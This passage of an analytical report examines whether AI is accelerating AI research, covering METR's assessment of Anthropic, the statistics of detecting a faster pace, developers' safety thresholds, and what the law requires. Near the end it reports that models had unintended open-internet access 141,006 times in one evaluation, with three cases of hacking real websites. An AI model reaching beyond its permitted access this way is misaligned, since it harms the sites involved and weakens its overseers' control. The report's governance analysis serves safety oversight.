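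That experiment used the tools of early 2025, and later tools are much better. But better tools also make the experiment harder to run. When METR tried to repeat it, some developers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI, and those developers may be the ones AI helps most.

Surveys are much easier to run, but the answers depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people can save hours on tasks of little value. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 a year later. The steady rise is more informative than any one figure if people's errors stay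 about the same from year to year.

METR (2026) gave little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the survey had a small sample and coarse answer options. METR also asked the company for more leading indicators.

"Four times as productive" can also mean several things. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy to swap it for employees who could do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. In April 2026, the essay called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

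The amount of code engineers produce can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to the figure, assuming each line was as good as before. Every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree with him.

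Code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level by the third quarter, according to Infobae's account of a securities filing. If this figure is comparable to the earlier one, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic's research sped up that much. Code has become so easy to produce that its volume is no longer a good measure of progress.

### How much of the research AI does

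In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how accurately those ratings identify who led a piece of work.

Even an accurate measure of AI's share of research work would be hard to translate into speed. Suppose that AI does a share s of the work instantly, and the same people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, which is 1.35 times at 26%, twice at 50%, ten times at 90% and twenty times at 95%. Most of the acceleration comes as the share nears 100%, when a small error in measuring it greatly changes the estimated speed.

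A rising share may still give early warning because it moves well before the pace does. The writer Benjamin Todd projected from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this projection as agreeing with other methods. But a projection from a few months of data assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

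Google DeepMind's experience is a reason for caution. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that although AI wrote most of the company's production code, the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

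The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are compatible. Ideas get harder to find, so progress that looks steady might have slowed without AI's help, and a capability index can't show this on its own.

In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is an improvement the size of a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Waiting for the late sign would mean responding only after a lot of progress, since four months at that pace equal 20 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI has also tested models on 20 problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day. These problems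 mattered to real research, but the score is coarse because each problem counts for five percentage points.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest measurement so far of one company's overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

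METR defined acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates, so an acceleration of two means a year now brings as much progress as two years did before. It also separated how much faster Anthropic had become from how much of the speedup was due to AI. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean account, gives METR's invented example. A quantity used to double every year and now grows ninefold, but would grow threefold without AI. The pace is log 9 / log 2, or about 3.2, times the old one, and AI's contribution is log 9 / log 3, or exactly 2. Nobody can observe how fast the quantity would grow without AI, so that rate has to be guessed.

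The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 they rose by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how the estimate changes under other analyses:

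| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty varies alone produces the whole range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers might mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

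METR weighed this together with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They were less sure that the same held for broader work.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI would then account for about 11 of the extra 14 points a year. Without AI, Anthropic would be gaining about 18 points a year, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*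 (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI's help they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Working alone, AI was not yet producing major advances in the core work of training models, but researchers saw "signs of life".

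Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

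METR has an incentive to stay on good terms with companies, since it could lose access if it criticizes them. It disclosed this, and also that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The disclosures help, but readers still can't check the main conclusion themselves. They can check the public index, which supports some acceleration but doesn't show how large it is or what caused it.

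### Other explanations for the speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes an explanation for faster AI progress that doesn't require AI to be speeding up its own development. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, and its rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled at about that time. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have gained the full benefit of the same method a year later than OpenAI.

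This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it could also account for the smaller speed-up across all developers. It fits less well with METR's view that AI caused most of the speed-up by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that view. More data could distinguish the two explanations, because a new training method should raise the pace once, whereas a strengthening loop should keep raising it.

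Progress may also have jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model than its predecessors, early in 2026. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the data quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of pace afterwards.

Mowshowitz concedes that people who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks that reading no longer holds once the unreleased internal models are included, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Outsiders who watched every release would therefore have had weaker evidence of acceleration than the company itself.

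The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and METR's team had not expected a large one.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress also depends on things other than their labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in three steps, each with its own assumption. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

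The first separates software from training compute. Progress comes from both, and METR found that training compute was not growing any faster, so software must account for the whole speed-up. If software used to provide half of all progress, it must now advance three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If it provided two thirds, it must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

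The second step converts software progress into the labour needed to produce it. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that research output is the square root of their product. If that compute grows as before, tripling the output takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.

The third step accounts for problems getting harder. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the company needs ever more labour to keep up the new pace. The number of staff is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra raises her estimate from between four and nine times to about ten times to account for several months of this. She stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

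Tenfold labour here means the work researchers could do if, in Cotra's comparison, they were in a bubble and lived through ten days for each day that passed outside. A team ten times as large would do less, because ten people get in each other's way and can't do in one day what one person does in ten.

The second assumption affects the answer most. This table keeps her range for software progress and changes only how labour and compute combine:

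| How labour and compute combine | Labour needed for twice the software progress | Labour needed for three times |
|---|---|---|
| Labour counts for two thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Cotra's assumption | 4 times | 9 times |
| Equal weights, but labour replaces compute less easily (elasticity 0.71) | 5.2 times | 22 times |

The starting figure matters almost as much. If software provides half of progress, METR's lower value of 1.3 requires only 2.6 times the labour before any allowance for harder problems, while its upper value of 3 requires 25 times. The uncertainty in METR's estimate grows at every step, so "about ten" is best read as a sign that AI already supplies several times the labour of the human staff.

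Cotra finds some support in staff reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Since people in METR's survey reported a larger gain in speed than in value, the true figure could be well below 12. The agreement between the two numbers may be a coincidence.

If the acceleration led to further acceleration, superintelligence would arrive within a year, by Cotra's simplest extrapolation. Whether the acceleration will sustain itself this way depends on the returns to research, and Davidson considers the evidence on those returns still inconclusive.

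### How long detection takes

An accurate indicator can still give a late warning, because a few noisy scores can't reveal a change of pace. Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by one point a month, and everyone knows this rate exactly. Then it starts to rise by two points a month. A company releases a model every two months, starting just as the pace changes, and each model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points.

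Analysts estimate the new rate by fitting a line through the new scores. The standard error of that rate, a measure of how far off it is likely to be, is 3 / √Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the month of each release and t̄ is the average month. With five releases, in months 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the sum is 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40, so the standard error is 3 / √40, or 0.47 points a month.

| Releases since the change | Months passed | Standard error (points a month) | Size of the change in standard errors |
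|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.28 | 3.5 |

Analysts commonly require a difference of two standard errors before they call a change real. Reaching that threshold takes five releases over eight months, during which AI makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old rate. Even then, the true change is only just above the threshold, so random errors have a nearly one in two chance of hiding it. Raising the chance of detection above 90% takes seven releases over a year.

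Measuring the change is harder in practice than in this example, because analysts rarely know the old rate exactly, they don't know when the change began, and the pace may keep changing while they measure it. In the earlier case with r at 2, the danger came 15.4 months after the first sign, so an eight-month delay would leave about seven months to respond.

Anthropic's case took longer. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025 and published its assessment 13 months later, in November 2026. It estimates that the progress made in those months would have taken about two years at the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company had crossed its own early-warning threshold by mid-July.

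### Getting the signal earlier

Private data could shorten the wait. Companies finish models weeks or months before the public sees them, and never release some of them. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic staff could use it. If that day comes two months before release, analysts who have the company's data get every signal two months sooner.

Companies also have more models to test and can test them more thoroughly. In the example, these changes have the following effects:

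| Data available | Releases needed | Months until the change exceeds two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| A model every two months, error of 3 points | 5 | 8 |
| A model every month, error of 3 points | 8 | 7 |
| A model every two months, error of 1.5 points | 4 | 6 |
| A model every month, error of 1.5 points | 5 | 4 |

Testing more models helps little by itself, because scores from a short period give a poor estimate of the trend's slope. It helps even less if the extra models are versions of one another and share the same errors. Better tests save more time, but the November update suggests that good tests are becoming harder to build. Analysts could also save two months by assuming that no one-off jump had occurred and comparing each score with the old trend, but that assumption would have been risky after Mythos.

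Leading indicators offer a larger gain because they can change before the pace does. By Cotra's arithmetic, labour has to rise several times over for progress to double, so a measure of labour should move much further than a measure of progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of metrics that includes several of this kind:

- How researchers divide their time. If they move from writing code to checking what AI wrote, automation is advancing even if no benchmark has changed.
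- How a company divides its computing power among different uses, which would show a growing workforce of AI researchers.
- The share of research spending that goes to equipment such as chips instead of people.
- How often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and what AI agents have permission to do.

Each metric can mislead on its own. The share spent on equipment also rises when chips become more expensive, and researchers may spend more time on checking because AI is making more mistakes. The paper therefore recommends using the metrics together. If AI made more of the important decisions while people found more faults in its work, the combination would be more worrying than either change alone.

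*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also asks companies to track how well people can still oversee the research. It compares the amount of oversight needed with the amount people achieve. Faster research can widen this gap because there are more decisions to review and staff lose touch with the details. A company could detect a widening gap without determining how fast capabilities were improving, and in some cases the gap may be the more urgent problem.

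Staff numbers, computing use and spending are the easiest metrics to collect because companies already record them. Recording how researchers spend their time takes somewhat more work, and randomised experiments that compare people with and without AI take much more. The paper suggests that companies report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. Outside groups could estimate some figures, such as the number of researchers a company employs, from public sources.

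Toner and colleagues agree that better access to indicators would be valuable, but they doubt that more data will end the disagreement over how fast AI will advance. Workshop participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other a slower rise and an early plateau. The groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could interpret the same result as confirming what it already believed. If Anthropic's pace doubled, for example, the first group could see the start of a loop, while the second could attribute the gain to automating the easy parts.

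Some disagreements would narrow if each side said in advance what it expected. If the late arrival of reasoning models caused Anthropic's speed-up, the pace should stay near its present level through 2027. If AI's help is growing stronger, the pace should rise again, and people inside the company should see labour measures rise first. With a new model every two months and errors as large as in the example, it would take most of a year to tell which explanation was right.

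People can also act on weaker evidence. If they responded to a change of one standard error instead of two, four releases would be enough in the example, and the wait would fall from eight months to six. But the chance that random error would cause a false alarm at any one check would rise from about 2% to 16%.

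## What happened when AI thresholds came near

A company can decide in advance how much evidence it needs before it acts by writing a threshold into its safety policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each done this for automated AI research. Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026, and its conduct before and after is the best evidence so far of how such promises work under pressure.

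### The three thresholds compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all consider both what AI can do in research and how fast AI is progressing. The Anthropic column below is based on version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. The other two columns are based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

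| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Critical: an AI agent outperforms human research scientists | AI could do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Pace | Progress is twice as fast as without AI's help, or the company expects it to be | Critical: a model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
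| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance councils |
| What follows | Work on security, monitoring and alignment, and published risk reports | High: stronger security. Critical: development halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

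The companies' thresholds require very different increases in the pace of progress. A doubling of that pace would satisfy the main condition of Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold increase. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a doubling was "substantial". Its first framework, in May 2024, gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as an example. The February 2025 version changed the example to a doubling of overall progress compared with 2020 to 2024, and the September 2025 version gives no figure.

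In Anthropic's example, AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement in a year. The pace must be double both the rate the company would expect without AI's help and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

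Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it expects a doubling but hasn't observed one. This allows an earlier warning, but outsiders can't check the forecast unless the company shares its evidence.

### How the promises changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 and left in place its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new threshold defined a dramatic speedup as double the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress.

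An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to put safeguards in place before deploying a model that had passed a threshold. For the threshold of dramatic acceleration, these included security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. However, the company could lower the requirements if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

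Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy in February. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. When AI reaches the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's own plan is to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development, and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
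- test its models systematically for signs of misalignment;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one independent reviewer.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover misuse by the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. Because AI may by then do much of the research behind the argument, reviewers should consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

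Anthropic's own plan is also fairly loose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises it as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself against, not "hard commitments".

The new policy requires Anthropic to delay development in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither rule applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but the company would make that decision at the time.

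OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly disclose that it is doing so and still protect against the risk better than that developer does. Google DeepMind has said that whether it adopts its full set of measures may depend on whether others do. Anthropic is unusual mainly in stating so clearly which measures it won't take alone.

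Anthropic has redefined the threshold for automated research twice since February, in April and in July. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI dramatically sped up research but other problems slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. Its reason was that the same balance might continue. The change makes sense if the purpose is to detect an explosion. But it also means that AI could take over much of a company's research without crossing the threshold, even though people would be losing their ability to oversee the work.

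### Two risk reports

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. By then, most of its autonomy tests were too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

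METR gave this survey little weight. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which affects about 6% of the results because only 16 people took part. More seriously, Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

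By August, Anthropic was reporting on acceleration directly. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of 15 July, one week after the latest change to the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic said that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the original speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

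The private version was less reassuring, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

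METR was right about the wording. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but a reader could take it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and 1.3 would have been much less urgent. At 1.97 times the old pace, two years' worth of progress takes one year and about six days. In Anthropic's example, that is a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold if the pace exactly doubled. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

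METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who considered the question leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

The August report also shows that how advanced a model looks can depend on the indicator used. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's combined capability index, equal to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic didn't train Model 2 in many general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, a general index could miss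 the models that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a company doing so in the United States has to describe the risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the passage on accelerating research:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
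- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It gave as its grounds how fast it was progressing overall and what it expected of future models, not anything it had observed in current ones.

Several other documents appeared between the last two filings. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. The same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding of doubled speed to a general audience. On 6 November Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

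On 9 November, one day before the declaration, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be right, because the system card covers one released model and the filing covers the company's overall progress and the models it expects to build. But Anthropic did not name those models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

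Earlier estimates had together given careful readers several weeks' notice that the threshold was near, so the declaration surprised them less than it might have. Late in September, Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5, and its estimate in a later system card was about 1.7. METR's main estimate, which included unreleased models, was 1.9. These figures don't all measure the same thing.

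### The training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

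His essay argues more broadly that decisions about how to build AI have become harder and more urgent as it overtakes people in one field after another. He says developers therefore need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He still rejects a general halt, partly because he expects great benefits from AI.

In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The effect is probably this small largely because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime and can include any improvements it finds in the delayed model.

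If the estimate is right, the delay gives the world almost no extra time to prepare. It could still make the next model safer, because training would start with better security and after more alignment work than if it had started in November. Outsiders can therefore judge the delay's value better by how much safety work Anthropic completes by January than by how long the delay lasts.

### Whether the threshold gave an early warning

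The warning seems to have come before the danger. METR judged that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, and nobody has reported a disaster caused by automated AI research. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, so at least some of the acceleration it was warning about had not yet happened.

But the warning came late, 13 months after progress sped up in October 2025. If the July models crossed the threshold, as METR thinks they may have, Anthropic took nearly four months to say so. At twice the old pace, that delay covered about as much progress as eight months did before. The company admitted in the filing that it had previously missed an acceleration and that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators.

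Very few people could check the declaration. Anthropic's policy requires the company to share the full risk reports with at least 200 employees, but the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, make the decisions, including whether the company has crossed the threshold. Both are co-founders of the company. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

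The Trust has substantial formal powers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the Trust can generally elect a majority of the board. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, although Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR still reviewed part of that report in its wider assessment, but it could not publish the company's forecasts for future models, which are the most important evidence for a threshold that is met based on expectations.

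Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could get the evidence to elected officials without revealing it to rivals, but Congress would need experts to interpret it.

Anthropic had decided only part of its response in advance. Its policy listed security, monitoring and alignment work, but the company had not promised to delay training for six weeks or to pause releases. It chose both measures 20 days after the declaration. The policy sets no deadline for the listed work and does not require the company to stop if the work is late.

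The policy's strictest duties depend on Anthropic having a "highly capable" model, one that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. If a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must get an outside review. The two rules on delaying development also use this term. But Anthropic said that its overall progress had met the threshold and that its newest released model had not. It is therefore unclear whether any model counts as highly capable and whether the duties apply.

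An if-then commitment is supposed to settle this kind of question before anyone has a reason to argue about it. Here, a clear statement that the threshold had been met did not oblige the company to adopt any particular safeguard, although it did take some precautions.

### The company's defence and its critics

Anthropic defends its weaker promises by pointing to its competitors. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do, so a careful company that stops while others continue could make matters worse. Then "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

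Amodei adds that a leading company can improve the whole industry. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

McCandlish has defended the redactions on similar grounds, though he acknowledged on social media that they made METR's conclusions harder to check. Keeping rivals from speeding up is a good reason not to publish technical methods, but a weaker reason to withhold Anthropic's forecasts of its own acceleration, unless a forecast would reveal how the company expects to achieve it.

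Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, credits the company with revealing much in the August report that it could have kept to itself, some of it alarming. But he complains that AI companies don't treat their thresholds as binding. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he would expect the company to change the threshold or find some other way around it. In his view, companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because they will always be able to find a reason for an exception.

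The evidence on this point is mixed. Anthropic revised its threshold one week before the date covered by a report in which it was a close call whether the threshold had been crossed. The company had explained the change, and there is no public evidence that the change altered the result. In November it declared the threshold met, though it could have cited a system card and the judgement of many researchers as grounds for waiting. A company that only wanted to avoid its obligations would have had little reason to do this. But the declaration was less of a burden than it would have been under the old policy, which required adequate safeguards first.

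Critics also doubt that Anthropic can monitor automated research as closely as it intends. Mowshowitz notes that the company's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that three of these cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review after the events at OpenAI. Its plan to log and analyse all critical development is aimed at this kind of failure, but the failure suggests that its monitoring is still far from that goal.

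Anthropic has a strong financial reason to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic is asking investors to fund the same development that the threshold is meant to warn about. By mid-November, it planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion.

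Competition explains why Anthropic won't promise to stop indefinitely on its own, but not why it had no smaller promises ready. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic can hold back briefly without waiting for its rivals. It could have written a delay of that length into its policy in February, along with the security work it had to finish before training resumed.

### What the law adds

Neither the European Union nor California has set a legal threshold for automated AI research. Both mostly require companies to set their own thresholds and explain them.

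The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

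A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider when looking for systemic risks. Signatories also define their own levels of risk, estimate when their models will reach the next one, and promise to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Commission can question whether they have followed the code.

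It is less clear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only for its own research. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but its introductory text says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even when a company uses them internally. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a company could argue that the law does not cover the software loop as long as the company keeps its strongest models to itself. Withdrawing a model from the market would also do little to stop a company that never planned to sell it.

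California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they manage the risk from using models internally. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

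SB 53 also allows civil penalties against a developer that breaks its own framework, but it doesn't specify how demanding the framework must be. Anthropic notes that it handles the law's requirements in separate documents from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce a promise made in that policy.

The penalty is at most $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The largest European fine, 3% of a year's turnover, is a stronger deterrent. At the same rate of revenue, it would be about $2 billion.

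The public learned from a securities filing, not through either of these laws, that Anthropic had met its threshold. Investors can sue a company that leaves serious risks out of its prospectus, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep its description of those risks up to date. That protection depends on the company selling shares to the public, so a developer that raised its money privately could cross the same threshold without publishing such a filing.

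## Precautions taken in advance for other technologies

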